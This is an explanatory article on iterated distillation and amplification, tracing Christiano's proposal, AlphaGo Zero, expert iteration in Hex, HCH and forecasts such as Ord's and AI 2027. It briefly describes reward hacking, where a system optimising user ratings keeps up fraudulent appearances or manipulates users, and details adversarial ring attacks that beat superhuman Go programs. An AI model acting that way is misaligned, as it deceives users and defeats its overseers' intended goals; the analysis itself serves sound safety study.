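# Iterated Distillation and Amplification as a Route Past Human Level, and How It Can Fail

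## What iterated distillation and amplification is

Iterated distillation and amplification (IDA) is a way of training an artificial intelligence system on the work of a slower and better version of itself. Amplification temporarily improves the system's answers by running many copies at once, allowing more time, adding tools or search, or putting a person in charge of the copies. Distillation then trains a new system to give those better answers directly and with fewer resources. Each round consists of these two steps and starts from the system that the previous round produced. Paul Christiano, an AI safety researcher, proposed the method in 2017 as a way to train very capable AI from human judgement. Since 2025, forecasters have also used the name for a process by which AI systems might raise their own ability beyond that of the best humans.

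### Copying people or chasing a score

These systems are *models*, programs whose behaviour depends on a very large set of adjustable numbers. Training adjusts these numbers to bring the model's output closer to what its makers want. A *language model* is trained on a large body of text to predict what comes next, and it writes by making such predictions one after another. Many recent language models write out intermediate steps, called a chain of thought, before they answer. A longer chain of thought takes more computation and often gives a better answer, which makes it a natural form of amplification.

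Training a model requires a training signal, which is a way of telling better output from worse. As Christiano and Dario Amodei wrote in OpenAI's *Learning complex goals with iterated amplification* (2018), this signal "has to come from somewhere".

In *imitation learning*, trainers collect examples of a human expert doing a task and train the model to predict what the expert would do in each situation. A model that predicted the expert perfectly would be only as good at the task as the expert. It might be faster and cheaper, and it might combine what many experts know, but the training doesn't push it towards actions that no expert would take.

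*Reinforcement learning* removes that ceiling. The model tries things, something scores the results, and training makes whatever scored well more likely. This can reinforce a strategy that no human has thought of, but it can also reinforce behaviour that exploits a flaw in the score. Christiano, Shlegeris and Amodei (2018), in *Supervising strong learners by amplifying weak experts*, imagine trainers who want a system to benefit society in the long run but cannot measure that, so they measure how satisfied its users say they are. A system that optimises hard for these ratings may learn to keep up fraudulent appearances or manipulate users into giving high ratings. This is usually called reward hacking, which *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* (2026) defines as behaviour that maximises the stand-in reward while degrading or bypassing the intended objective.

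Human scores help train a model when people can judge its work. A person can tell whether an email is polite, but hardly anyone can judge an economic policy or every detail of the defence of a large computer network. Christiano and colleagues call such tasks "beyond human scale". One could wait to see whether the economy grows, but a model learns very slowly from results that take years to arrive. In a later essay, *Thoughts on the impact of RLHF research*, Christiano gave the difficulty of evaluating consequences as one of the reasons for a long-standing interest in iterated amplification. Ordinary tasks may eventually present the same problem. According to *Self-Improvement of Large Language Models* (2026), once models approach or exceed human ability in a field, human feedback may no longer contain enough information to improve them.

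*Iterated Distillation and Amplification*, Ajeya Cotra's summary of Christiano's scheme, describes a trade-off between safety and ability in the choice of training method. Methods range from broad ones, such as rewarding a model for how satisfied people are with the eventual consequences of its actions, to narrow ones, such as imitation or having a person rate how reasonable each choice looks at the time. Narrow methods keep the model within the range of known human behaviour, which lowers the risk without removing it but severely limits what the model can do. IDA is an attempt to keep the narrow training while improving what the model copies.

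### What counts as human level

"Past human level" can mean several things that are easy to confuse. A scale by Morris and colleagues, which *Shaping AI's Impact on Billions of Lives* (2024) adopts, grades a system on each task by the share of people it outperforms: competent above 50%, expert above 90%, virtuoso above 99%, and superhuman when it beats everyone. On that scale, DeepMind's program AlphaGo, which beat a world champion at the board game Go, is superhuman at Go but not even competent at anything else.

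Other definitions emphasise breadth. *A Definition of AGI* (2025) defines artificial general intelligence as AI that at least matches the versatility and proficiency of a well-educated adult, a level that most specialists exceed in their own field. *From AGI to ASI* (Genewein, Franklin and colleagues, 2026) describes superintelligence as a system more capable than large organisations of humans.

A system might match a typical expert, beat the best person at one task, or beat the best people at nearly everything. Go programs passed the best players years ago. The contentious claim about IDA is that the same kind of loop could produce a system that beats the best people at nearly everything.

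### The loop, step by step

Cotra's running example is a personal assistant. A person, H, does the job well, which involves reading instructions, writing emails and arranging meetings. Trainers use imitation learning to produce a model, A[0], that does the job as H would. A[0] has no skill that H lacks, but it runs much faster than a person, and many copies of it can run at once.

H now becomes a manager. H asks one copy to find the best time for the client's recurring team meeting, another to work out what the client should have for lunch, and another to balance the client's personal budget. The answers come back quickly, each roughly as good as the one H would have reached alone with more time, and H puts them together. Cotra writes Amplify(H, A[0]) for the whole arrangement of H, the copies, and aids such as an external memory. It costs far more to run than a single copy and makes better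 decisions than H or A[0] could make alone. Trainers then teach a new model, A[1], to reproduce quickly what the arrangement produces. In the next round H manages copies of A[1], and A[2] learns from that stronger team. In Cotra's pseudocode the whole procedure is very short:

```
A ← random initialization
repeat:
    A ← Distill(Amplify(H, A))
```

The arrow means that the result on the right replaces the previous A. H is the same person throughout and takes part in every amplification step. Cotra's wording, in which the amplified system "takes over the role of H as the overseer", led at least one reader to think that the human drops out after the first round. The overseer is whoever supplies the answers or judgements that the model learns from. At the start this is H alone, and afterwards it is H with assistants.

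The pseudocode starts with a random model, but in effect the procedure begins with Distill(H). If the assistants give useless answers, H ignores them and does the task unaided. Amplify(H, A) is then just H, and the first round amounts to learning from the human alone. Christiano and colleagues describe the start of training in the same way. The model begins by answering at random and first learns the simple answers that the human can give without help. Once it gives those reliably, the human can answer slightly harder questions by breaking them into simple ones, and the model learns these answers too.

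This gradual picture usefully corrects the story of the personal assistant, in which A[0] is nearly as able as H after its first training. Cotra acknowledges that the story assumes a much more powerful kind of imitation learning than existed at the time. A commenter still found the assumption misleading, and cited a discussion in which Christiano had said he would probably correct it. The first model may be far worse than H, but the loop needs H and several copies of the model to do better together than one copy does alone.

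Another commenter on Cotra's post counted how the help builds up, assuming that H always consults two copies and that distillation loses nothing. The starting model is a rock, which counts as zero humans. The first trained model counts as one human. The second counts as three, because it matches a human with two such helpers. The third counts as seven, and the model after *n* rounds counts as 2ⁿ − 1, which is 1,023 after ten rounds.

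Whether a thousand people who split up a question think much better than one is a separate matter, and real distillation loses some ability. Anthony, Tian and Barber built an early version of the loop for a board game. In *Thinking Fast and Slow with Deep Learning and Tree Search* (2017), they say its speed depends on the gap between the fast learner and the improved expert it copies, and on how close the next learner comes to that expert. In the simplest terms, if amplification adds *a* to the model's ability and distillation loses *d*, a round gains *a* − *d*, so progress stops when *d* equals *a*.

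Cotra lists conditions that seem necessary for the scheme to work, though probably not sufficient. Distillation must preserve alignment, meaning that the fast model continues to act as H would want and picks up no aims of its own. Amplification must also preserve alignment, so that the way H combines the copies introduces no harmful aim. Finally, if any system, however intelligent, could solve a problem, then at least some humans must be able to solve it too, given unlimited time and memory and assistants about as clever as themselves. That is a lot to assume, and Cotra does not prove it in the summary. The summary also leaves Distill and Amplify as placeholders for procedures that were not fully worked out and that, in Cotra's account, rely on capabilities nobody yet had.

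### Where the idea came from

The philosopher Toby Ord, in Forethought's *Inference Scaling Reshapes AI Governance* (2025), traces the loop to three separate pieces of work from 2017. Anthony and colleagues called theirs Expert Iteration and tested it on Hex, a game in which two players race to connect opposite sides of a board. Their "expert" is a search program that looks ahead through possible moves. Their "apprentice" is a neural network that learns to quickly predict what the search would choose, and its predictions then steer the next search towards promising moves. They compare this to the way a human player's study improves their intuition, which then makes further study more productive. The program started with no knowledge of strategy and eventually beat MoHex 1.0, then the most recent publicly available champion program.

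DeepMind's AlphaGo Zero used the same structure for Go and went far beyond the best human players.

Christiano came to the idea through his work on safety. By March 2017 he was describing a scheme in which a human consults a model thousands of times in an hour and the next model learns from the result. When AlphaGo Zero appeared that autumn, he welcomed it as a proof of concept for his strategy in *AlphaGo Zero and capability amplification*, a post of October 19, 2017. In both cases, he wrote, a fast model learns to predict what a slower process built out of that same model will decide. As the model improves, so does the process, so the model's training target keeps changing.

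### Two uses of the name

Go has rules that settle who won, and Expert Iteration and AlphaGo Zero both depend on such rules. A personal assistant's work has no equivalent, and Christiano's proposal deliberately does without an outside score. OpenAI gives the example of network security, where a person might split the job of defending a set of servers and routers into attacks on the servers, attacks on the routers, and how the two could interact. No program grades the finished plan, and what makes it good is implicit in how the person divides the question and combines the answers. Christiano and Amodei describe iterated amplification as building a training signal from scratch, whereas expert iteration reinforces one that already exists.

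That freedom could let the model drift away from reality. In the comments under Christiano's October post, a reader pointed out that Go prevents this because somebody eventually wins. Christiano agreed that AlphaGo Zero is "better-grounded" in this sense and more likely to be stable, and said the worry partly motivated the experiments he and his colleagues ran on toy problems in 2018.

Later descriptions of iterated distillation and amplification keep the loop but no longer include the manager. In Ord's version, developers take a language model, amplify it by letting it reason at great length before it answers, train a new model to reach the same final answers without the long reasoning, and repeat. In *AI 2027*, an April 2025 scenario that follows a fictional AI company month by month, amplification also includes running many copies in parallel and keeping only the best results. Amplification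 in these versions is mostly extra computation. Something still has to decide which results are best, and this is easiest when a program can do it. Ord singles out mathematics and programming, and *AI 2027* acknowledges that the techniques often need some ground truth to work from. Later in the scenario, models become good enough at judging less clear-cut work that the techniques rely less on ground truth.

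A modest form of this is already standard practice. A model generates candidate solutions, a check filters out the bad ones, and the same model trains on the rest. *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) describes this as distillation turning into self-improvement, because the teacher and student are the same model, and finds it most powerful when checking takes little work.

The two uses overlap somewhat. Ord also considers essays, which a system could edit and assess over several rounds even though no program can prove an essay right. Christiano and colleagues suspected that in many important applications they would learn a reward function from the amplified system and train the model to maximise it. The model would then be trained on a score again, but one based on human judgement. One commenter on Cotra's post thought the imitation version was safe and the reward version unsafe, and asked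 for the two to have separate names.

The difference matters most in judging evidence. A language model that keeps improving over many rounds on problems with a proof checker is good evidence that Ord's kind of loop works, at least in mathematics. It is weak evidence that a person could direct a thousand copies of a model to answer a question when nobody can check the answer. Christiano's argument for safety also doesn't apply to Ord's kind of loop, because the argument depends on every answer the model learns to give being based on a human's judgement.

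## How the loop took a Go program past the best humans

In Go, two players take turns placing black and white stones on a 19-by-19 grid. A player captures stones by surrounding them, and whoever controls more of the board at the end wins. The game has about 10¹⁷² possible positions, far too many for any computer to search, so a program needs something like a strong player's sense of which moves are worth considering. DeepMind's early versions of AlphaGo got that sense from records of human games. One of them, AlphaGo Lee, beat the champion Lee Sedol in March 2016. *Mastering the Game of Go without Human Knowledge* (Silver, Schrittwieser and colleagues, 2017) describes how AlphaGo Lee's successor, AlphaGo Zero, began with random moves and learned only from games against itself.

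### One round of AlphaGo Zero

AlphaGo Zero has a single neural network, which takes in the board and the last few moves and produces two outputs. The first is a list of 362 probabilities, one for each point on the board and one for passing. Moves that look more promising get higher probabilities. The second is a number, called the value, that predicts the winner on a scale from −1 (a certain loss for the player to move) to +1 (a certain win). The network starts with random settings, so at first both outputs are useless.

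The amplification step is Monte Carlo tree search, which looks ahead by building a tree of moves and replies, one position at a time. Each simulation starts at the current position and moves down the tree. At every position it picks the move with the highest score, which is the average value of the positions already explored beyond that move plus a bonus. The bonus is large for moves that the network ranked highly and shrinks as the search tries them more often. When the simulation reaches a position that is not yet in the tree, the network evaluates it once, and the new value goes into the average of every move on the path to it. In training, AlphaGo Zero ran 1,600 simulations for each move, which took about 0.4 seconds.

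Suppose the network gives move A a probability of 60% and move B only 10%. The search spends its first simulations mostly on A. If the positions beyond A keep getting poor values, A's average falls, its bonus shrinks, and the search turns to B. If the positions beyond B keep getting better values, B may end with most of the visits. The search has then corrected the network's initial probabilities by using the same network to evaluate positions a few moves ahead. The share of visits each move receives is therefore usually a better guide to good play than the initial probabilities.

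Distillation makes the network give that better guidance straight away. For every position in its self-play games, the program stores the search's visit shares, written π, and the final result, *z*, which is +1 for a win and −1 for a loss. Training then adjusts the network to make this quantity as small as possible:

```
(z − v)² − π · log p + c‖θ‖²
```

The first term is the squared error of the value *v* as a prediction of the result. The second shrinks as the network's move probabilities *p* approach the search's visit shares π. The third discourages extreme settings of θ, the network's adjustable numbers. Copying π alone would teach the network to match its own search, including its faults, but training on the game results also ties the network's values to who wins.

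DeepMind's system played 25,000 games per round. After every 1,000 training steps, the new network played 400 games against the best one so far, with both using search. It took over generating the training games only if it won more than 55% of them, so a bad stretch of training couldn't make the teacher worse. To keep the games varied, the program chose its early moves partly at random and added noise to the move probabilities at the start of each search, so it sometimes tried moves that the network rated poorly. The gain in any one round was small (Silver and Hassabis, 2017, *AlphaGo Zero*), but each gain improved the games that the next network learned from.

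### From random moves to 100–0

DeepMind trained AlphaGo Zero from scratch twice, and accounts often confuse the two runs. The first run lasted about three days and 4.9 million games. After 36 hours the program was stronger than AlphaGo Lee. At 72 hours it played AlphaGo Lee under the conditions of the Lee Sedol match and won 100 games to 0. AlphaGo Zero used 4 of Google's specialised chips, while AlphaGo Lee used 48. The second run used a network with twice as many layers and lasted about 40 days and 29 million games. Toby Ord counts about 1,160 rounds, at 25,000 games a round. The program probably improved in fewer rounds than that, because when a new network failed the 400-game test, the old champion stayed in place for another batch.

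AlphaGo Zero surpassed the best humans without playing more and more like them. Silver and colleagues trained a second network of the same design to predict the moves in human games. It picked the professional's move in 54% of test positions, compared with 49% for the self-taught network from the three-day run, but the self-taught program beat it within the first 24 hours of training. AlphaGo Zero rediscovered standard corner sequences that professionals use and later came to prefer variations that nobody had known. It also learned about ladders, chains of captures that can run across the board, only late in training, though they are among the first things a human beginner learns. *A Study of Solving Life-and-Death Problems in Go Using Relevance-Zone Based Solvers* (2025) notes that ELF OpenGo, a later program of the same kind, often mishandled ladders.

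The 100–0 score slightly overstates the loop's contribution, because AlphaGo Zero also had a better network design than AlphaGo Lee. When Silver and colleagues trained four designs on the same set of games, one architectural change added over 600 rating points and another added about 600 more. The total gap between the two programs in the final tournament was 1,446 points. AlphaGo Zero's training is stronger evidence for the loop than the match. It began with random moves and used no human games, so all of the program's skill came from repeated search and copying, given only the rules of Go.

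### What the ratings mean

Elo ratings are calculated from game results, and only the differences between them matter. A player rated *d* points above another has an expected share of wins of 1 / (1 + 10^(−*d*/400)), which is 50% for equal ratings and about 75% for a 200-point gap. After the 40-day run, DeepMind held a tournament with five seconds of thinking time per move. The last column below applies the formula to the resulting ratings.

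| Player | Elo rating | Expected result against AlphaGo Zero with search |
|---|---|---|
| AlphaGo Zero with search | 5,185 | – |
| AlphaGo Master, which beat top professionals 60–0 online | 4,858 | wins 13% of games |
| AlphaGo Lee | 3,739 | wins about 1 game in 4,100 |
| AlphaGo Fan, which beat the European champion in 2015 | 3,144 | wins about 1 game in 127,000 |
| AlphaGo Zero's network alone | 3,055 | wins about 1 game in 211,000 |

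We can check the formula against one real match. It gives AlphaGo Zero an 87% chance of beating AlphaGo Master in a game, and AlphaGo Zero won 89 of 100 games played at a slower pace. The figures for larger gaps, such as one upset in 211,000 games, are extrapolations because nobody plays enough games to test them.

The player in the bottom row is the distilled model by itself. It looks at the board once and plays its most probable move, without searching. Ord, writing for Forethought, puts the world's best human players in the low 3,000s and this network at roughly the level of a human professional. So the network alone had only about caught up with the best humans, and it went far beyond them when combined with search.

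Distillation kept enough of the search's strength to make the network far stronger than when it started. Without searching ahead, it was nearly as strong as AlphaGo Fan, which needed a full search on 176 graphics processors. But it was up to 2,130 Elo points weaker than its teacher. The true loss was probably somewhat smaller, because that gap was measured against a tournament version that searched for five seconds a move, while the search that taught the network ran for 0.4 seconds. The share kept can't be given as a meaningful percentage, because the Elo scale has no natural zero. Some loss of this kind seems unavoidable. A fixed network has to fit what it learned from millions of searches into one quick judgement, and in Go the right move can depend on details that only show up when a player works through the sequence of moves.

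On Ord's account, search added more than copying lost until about day 40, when the program reached its plateau and the network could no longer get meaningfully better at predicting the search. Silver and colleagues don't describe the end of the run as a plateau, and David Silver has since suggested that the method could have improved much further. Peter Doggers, in *Creator David Silver On AlphaZero's (Infinite?) Strength*, reports Silver's prediction about AlphaZero, the version that also learned chess. Silver predicted that a rerun of the algorithm with much more computing power would beat the old system 100–0, that a later rerun would beat that one by the same score, and that this would continue for at least his lifetime. If that is right, the plateau at day 40 was a limit of that particular network size and amount of search. Silver offered this as a testable hypothesis, and the 100–0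 results can't continue forever in a game that has a best possible way to play.

### The same loop in Hex

Anthony and colleagues ran expert iteration on a 9-by-9 Hex board, using about 100,000 times less training computation than AlphaGo Zero. The small scale let them measure the two halves of a round separately, which the AlphaGo Zero results don't allow.

The first step was distillation, with a plain tree search as the expert, running 10,000 simulations per move without a neural network. One apprentice learned only which move the search finally chose, and another learned how the search had divided its visits among all the moves. Both failed to predict the expert's choice nearly half the time, but the second was about 50 Elo points stronger. Visit shares carry more information because they show when two moves are almost equally good, so that confusing them matters little, and when only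 one move is good. AlphaGo Zero's π is the same kind of target.

Anthony and colleagues then let the apprentice play, used the expert to choose moves in the positions that came up, and added the results to the training data. Three more batches of 100,000 positions raised the apprentice by another 120 points. It then won 87 of 162 games against the search it had copied. Distillation had lost almost nothing, whereas in Go it lost 2,130 points, probably because this first expert was weak and the board small, which left less for the network to miss.

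In the amplification step that came next, the apprentice guided the search, which then beat the original unguided search in 97% of games. The network made each simulation take about twice as long, but giving the unguided search twice as many simulations raised its win rate only to 56%. The improvement therefore came almost entirely from what the network had learned rather than from extra computing time. The loop depends on later apprentices surpassing the experts that taught earlier ones, and over further rounds they did so comfortably.

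The final program won 75% of games against the hand-built MoHex 1.0 when each side used 10,000 search steps, and 59% when MoHex had ten times as many. It was still improving when training stopped. Anthony and colleagues are cautious about this result because MoHex 2.0 was about 250 points stronger than the version they could obtain, tournaments use larger boards, and they didn't test their program against people. The Hex work is good evidence that the mechanism works as its designers intended, but the evidence that it can pass the best humans comes from Go.

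### Superhuman programs that lose to bad Go

KataGo is a free Go program that learns much as AlphaGo Zero did, and with search it plays far better than any human. Wang, Gleave and colleagues (2022), in *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs*, trained an opponent solely to beat it. The opponent played many games against a frozen copy of KataGo. It could use KataGo's network to predict replies, but it couldn't see the network's internal settings.

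The first attack worked only when KataGo played with little or no search. It got KataGo to pass too early, which ended the game when the computer scoring rules gave the attacker more points. Wang and colleagues stopped this with a simple restriction on passing, then trained a new attacker. Its strategy is much harder to dismiss as a technicality. It draws KataGo into building a large ring of connected stones, then surrounds the ring and captures it. KataGo's estimate of its winning chances stays above 99% through most of such a game and often collapses only one move before the capture.

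The attack won 97% of games against KataGo with 4,096 search steps per move, which already makes it much stronger than the best humans. More search helped, but KataGo still lost 36 games out of 50 with ten million steps per move, which takes over an hour on good consumer hardware. The attacking program is so weak that human amateurs beat it, even though its training used about 14% as much computation as KataGo's.

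The attack also works for a human who can't query the victim without limit. Kellin Pelrine, a Go expert who co-wrote the paper, studied the recorded games and then repeated the trick without computer help. Pelrine won more than 90% of games against a top-ranked KataGo program on a public server, and won even after giving it a nine-stone head start, which would let a human professional beat practically anyone. Other people have since used the same trick against several other leading programs.

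KataGo's developers responded in December 2022 by starting a small fraction of its training games from positions where the attack was already under way. The original attacker soon stopped winning. Wang and colleagues trained the attacker further, and it then won 47% of games against the repaired KataGo at 4,096 steps, using a slightly different version of the ring.

Tseng, McLean and colleagues (2024), in *Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?*, went on to test three defences more thoroughly, and fresh attackers got through all of them:

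- **More practice positions.** By May 2024 KataGo had done more than twice as much of this special training. A new attacker still won 56% of games against it at 65,536 search steps per move. Another, trained against the version from December 2023, found an unrelated trick in which KataGo gives away two stones for no good reason.
- **An arms race.** Over nine rounds, the researchers trained a defender against the latest attacker and then an attacker against the new defender. The final defender beat every earlier attacker. A newly trained one, with less than 5% of the defender's computation, won 81% of games when the defender used 512 search steps, though only 4% at 4,096.
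- **A different kind of network.** KataGo's developer suspected that its network judged groups of stones too locally to handle a large ring. Tseng and colleagues built a strong program on another architecture, a vision transformer, and it lost 78% of games to the same type of attack.

These defences made attacks harder, and protecting a program against any one known attack turned out to be easy. But the protection didn't carry over to variations that a human player would treat as the same problem. Human novices can learn to defend against the ring from a short explanation.

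With the network design ruled out, Tseng and colleagues consider self-play a likely cause, though they can't exclude a weakness of deep learning in general. A program that plays only itself rarely reaches positions that neither side would choose, so the result of every game can be accurate without ever correcting a mistake about those positions. The search can repeat the mistake because it uses the same network to judge where each line of play ends up. Unless it reads all the way to the capture, it rates the ring as safe, and the next network is trained to give the same judgment. In the Lex Fridman interview that Doggers reports, Silver argued that the way to remove a system's errors is to let it correct them through more rounds of learning. KataGo's official training had used the equivalent of over 15,000 days on a single graphics processor before anyone found the ring, and the error was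 still there.

KataGo still beats professionals who play normally. But a loop that raises average performance far above the human level can leave errors that no competent human would make. Go should have been one of the easier domains in which to avoid them, because the program trains against an opponent that is always trying to win, and an attacker can only place a stone or pass.

### What Go supplied

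AlphaGo Zero used no human games, but it had the exact rules of Go. It could compute with certainty the position that followed any move, so every line of play it searched could occur in a real game. It could also play millions of games without waiting for anything in the outside world. A World Economic Forum (2017) article pointed out that many practical problems are too expensive to simulate in this way or have much less clear rules, and Silver has said of the real world that "no one gives us the rules". DeepMind loosened the requirement with MuZero, a successor to AlphaGo Zero that learns its own model of a game instead of receiving the rules, but MuZero still learned from games with definite outcomes.

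Every game also had a definite result. The scoring rules that people use are ambiguous if a game stops before the players have settled who owns what, so DeepMind trained with stricter rules that can score any final position, and it ended games that ran past 722 moves. The results gave the network's value estimates a correct target. They also let DeepMind use the 400-game match to check that a new version was better before using it to train the next, and nobody could run a similar test on Cotra's personal assistant.

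Finally, researchers already had a way to turn computing time into better moves. Monte Carlo tree search had produced strong amateur Go programs years before AlphaGo, and in Hex it improved with more simulations even without a network to guide it. DeepMind could therefore count on the amplified player being better than the network it started from in each round. There is no comparable guarantee that 1,600 further rounds of thought would improve an economic policy.

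## The argument that the loop could pass human level in general

Nobody expects to find rules for economics or medicine as exact as the rules of Go. The argument for a general version of the loop is that weaker conditions would be enough. It has four premises:

1. The amplified system does better than the model on its own.
2. Distillation keeps a useful part of that gain.
3. The gain doesn't shrink to nothing as the model improves.
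4. The signal that separates better answers from worse ones stays accurate.

If all four premises hold for enough rounds, the model eventually passes the best humans at whatever the signal measures. None is absurd, but to pass human level in general, the loop needs all four to hold at once, round after round, in nearly every field people work in.

### The arithmetic of the climb

Let a(t) be the model's ability after *t* rounds, g(a) the amount that amplification adds to a model of ability *a*, and *r* the share of that gain that distillation keeps. Then:

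```
a(t+1) = a(t) + r · g(a(t))
```

*Paul's research agenda FAQ*, an outline that Christiano endorsed as a reasonable account of his views, describes a round as two steps forward in amplification and one step back in distillation. Taken literally, that makes *r* one half.

The numbers in the table below are invented for illustration. In every row, *r* is 0.8 and the first gain is 100 points, so the first round adds 80 points. The rows differ only in what happens to the gain after that.

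| Gain from amplification | Total rise after 10 rounds | After 100 rounds | Ceiling |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stays at 100 | 800 | 8,000 | none |
| Falls by 10% each round | 521 | 800 | 800 |
| Halves each round | 160 | 160 | 160 |
| 100, then 100/2, 100/3, 100/4 and so on | 234 | 415 | none |

With constant gains, the model rises 80 points a round without limit. With halving gains, it adds 80, 40, 20 and so on, and the total never exceeds 160. The third premise is a little loose as worded, because the outcome depends on how the gains add up. In the last row, the gain shrinks towards zero, yet the total grows without limit, though very slowly.

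A loop with a ceiling can still pass human level if the ceiling is high enough. Suppose the best humans are 130 points above the starting model. The loop whose gains halve each round passes them in its third round and then stalls. If they are 200 points above, that loop never reaches them, but the loop whose gains fall by 10% each round passes them in its third round. So the belief that the loop must eventually stall is not by itself a reason to think it will stall below the best humans.

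The share *r* needn't stay constant either. If Ord is right about AlphaGo Zero's plateau, search was still greatly improving the network's play when the network stopped learning from it. On his account, *g* was still large but *r* had fallen to about zero, so the second premise had failed while the third still held.

The formula doesn't represent the fourth premise, because *a* is whatever the training signal measures. If the signal is wrong, *a* can keep rising while the model gets no better at the real task. The formula also assumes a scale on which a gain of 100 points means the same thing everywhere. Go players have Elo ratings, but general ability has no agreed unit, so the numbers illustrate how the argument works but can't be used to forecast anything.

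### Why any help at all might be enough

Christiano and colleagues argue that the first premise can hold even if a team of a thousand assistants would be inefficient, because the copies only need to help "at all". If ten copies working together do 10% better than one copy alone, the team is wasteful, but its answers are still better than the model's own, so the model can learn from them.

Their example is a choice between two designs for a city's public transport. Several copies estimate costs, look for risks and work out which passengers each design would serve badly. A final copy then uses their notes to compare the designs. It should do better than a copy that makes a snap judgement without the notes, even if the problem was divided clumsily.

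Small gains could also compound. If amplification always improved the model by 10% and distillation kept four-fifths of that gain, each round would add 8%, and the model's ability would double in about nine rounds. So a helper that would hardly be worth using in ordinary work could be valuable inside the loop.

Christiano and colleagues also compare the amplified system with human organisations, which can often do things that no individual could. They think copies of a model should be easier to coordinate than people. The copies can work one after another when a task can't be split into parallel parts. Their training also gives them no purpose except solving the problem they are given, so the person in charge doesn't have to manage office politics or conflicting interests.

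The comparison is fair evidence for the first premise, but organisations gain a lot from bringing together people who know different things, as a hospital does with surgeons and anaesthetists, and ten copies of one model all have the same blind spots. Tools and different instructions can make the copies less alike, but they can't supply knowledge that none of the copies has.

Showing that amplification gives "any help at all" also doesn't support the third premise, that the gains add up to enough. In the table, amplification helps in every round of the loop with halving gains, but that loop never gets past 160 points. Supporting the premise requires some account of what a very large number of cooperating reasoners could do.

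### HCH and the threshold of generality

Christiano described an ideal version of such a group in 2016. In his thought experiment, a person called Hugh has a machine that answers any question exactly as Hugh would if he had the machine. Asking the machine is like asking another Hugh, who can ask a further Hugh, and so on without end. Christiano named this process HCH, for "Humans Consulting HCH".

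Ought was a research organisation that tested ways of dividing up thinking. Its *A taxonomy of approaches to capability amplification* describes HCH alongside more practical arrangements. In one, a person is called many times in a row and leaves notes each time for the next call. In another, each person can call further people, who can make calls of their own, up to a fixed total. HCH is the second arrangement without the limit.

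HCH is roughly the limit of Christiano's version of the loop. If distillation lost nothing, successive models would match deeper trees of Hughs. Christiano concluded that if even unlimited copies of Hugh working together can't do a task, no number of rounds will produce a model that can do it by this route.

Some tasks suit a tree of Hughs well. If the task is to choose where to buy a house, one copy could check a neighbourhood's safety, another could check its prices, and copies higher up could compare the summaries. Christiano also gave a much harder case, in which Hughs who have never learned calculus and work for only one day each must write a very good textbook on general relativity. Perhaps no Hugh could understand the theory in a day. Many copies would then each have to understand a fragment of it, and together they would still have to write sentences that explain the theory correctly.

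People who think HCH could manage this usually appeal to a threshold of generality. A slow computer can run any program that a fast one can, given enough time and memory. Similarly, they claim, a reasoner above some threshold can solve any solvable problem with enough time and helpers, and greater intelligence only makes the work faster. Human society developed quantum mechanics, which no society of chimpanzees would ever do, however long it lasted. On this view, at least some humans are above the threshold, so HCH could eventually solve any problem that any reasoner could. Cotra's condition about humans with unlimited time and memory is a version of the same claim.

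The comparison with chimpanzees is good evidence of a threshold below human level, but much weaker evidence that there isn't another above it. A chimpanzee couldn't have listed the problems it was unable to understand, and we may not be able to either. Quantum mechanics also came from people who studied for years, differed greatly in talent and could run experiments, whereas Hugh has one day and the help of copies of himself.

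In criticizing Christiano's proposal, Eliezer Yudkowsky, another AI safety researcher, raised a further problem with the comparison to computers. Enough people following simple instructions could carry out any computer program by hand, including a superintelligent one that none of them understood. We would then have no more reason to trust the result than if the program had run on a chip. The threshold claim therefore helps Christiano only if the people can solve hard problems by reasoning that they understand, at least in pieces. This objection doesn't matter to someone who only wants a more capable model.

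### The version for language models

Ord's version, in the essay for Forethought, replaces Hugh with long reasoning. The starting model, M₀, is something like OpenAI's GPT-4o, which learned good quick judgement from a huge amount of text but answers without much deliberation. M₁ learns to immediately give the answers that M₀ reaches only after long hidden reasoning, like that of OpenAI's later model o1.

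In the second round, M₁ begins its long reasoning with quick judgements that are as good as some of M₀'s slow conclusions, so the same amount of thinking should take it further. This is a plausible reason why the gain would continue from one round to the next, and Ord treats AlphaGo Zero as a proof of concept.

Ord didn't predict that the process would work. Ord warns in the essay that it might plateau quickly, which would mean the third premise fails. It might also need rapidly growing models to hold what each round teaches, which would undermine the second premise, or it might need too many rounds or years of engineering. In a 2025 interview with the careers organisation 80,000 Hours, Ord put the chance that the literal procedure works below 50%, and perhaps at 10%, but thought there was a substantial possibility that something like it would work and lead to explosive improvement. These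 are one person's rough odds, but Ord did the most to revive the idea, and the odds are much lower than a reader of the essay might expect.

Much of Ord's doubt in the interview was about whether the loop could pass human level in general. A program can't grade an email that argues a case to a regulator the way it can grade a proof, and you can't send the regulator 10,000 different emails to see which ones persuade. So a general loop needs either a usable training signal in nearly every field or skills that carry over from the fields that have one.

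Ord was wary of assuming that skill in one subject would carry over to others. DeepMind's early Atari work used one training method for about 50 video games, but it had to train a separate player for each game, and skill at one didn't help with another. People who win programming contests tend to be good at other kinds of thinking too, but Ord wasn't sure the same would be true of models. In the same interview, though, Ord said that language models do transfer what they learn across subjects, and counted this among their big successes. A loop that starts from a language model may therefore keep some of that breadth even if its training signal comes from a few subjects.

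*AI 2027* is more confident. In March 2027 its fictional company, OpenBrain, finds an efficient way to run the loop on a model named Agent-3. Amplification lets Agent-3 think for longer, use tools and consult other AIs, and it often notices its own mistakes or comes up with new insights. This produces many research attempts, each labelled a success or a failure. Distillation then uses reinforcement learning to train Agent-3 to reach in a single step results that used to take it a lot of thought, and Agent-3 becomes better than the best human programmers.

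The scenario then extends the loop to "more subjective things", such as the quality of a piece of work, on the assumption that models have become good enough at judging them. The extension from coding to general ability depends entirely on this assumption, which restates the fourth premise without arguing for it. Even in the story the extension is incomplete, because the company still struggles to teach research taste, the sense of which experiments are worth running. The writers attribute this to slower feedback and a shortage of data. They later added a note that 2027 had been their most likely year and that their median estimates were somewhat later.

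This passage opens with the claim that self-improvement for general intelligence "had seen minor successes before", and links to the 2018 paper by Christiano and colleagues. One critic objected that the paper covers only five narrow algorithmic tasks and so can't support a claim about general intelligence. A defender replied that the link was background and that nobody was using it to justify the later step to subjective work.

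Christiano and colleagues wrote that their experiments don't show whether people can break up interesting real-world tasks, and a hand-coded algorithm stood in for the human, so the critic is right about the link. The defender is also right that the scenario doesn't extrapolate from those results, so the step to subjective work is a forecast that readers have to judge on other evidence.

### Thinking can't replace missing evidence

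Repeating the loop does not supply facts that nobody has collected, so it cannot settle questions that depend on them. Similarly, a detective cannot learn what a file's missing pages said by rereading the rest.

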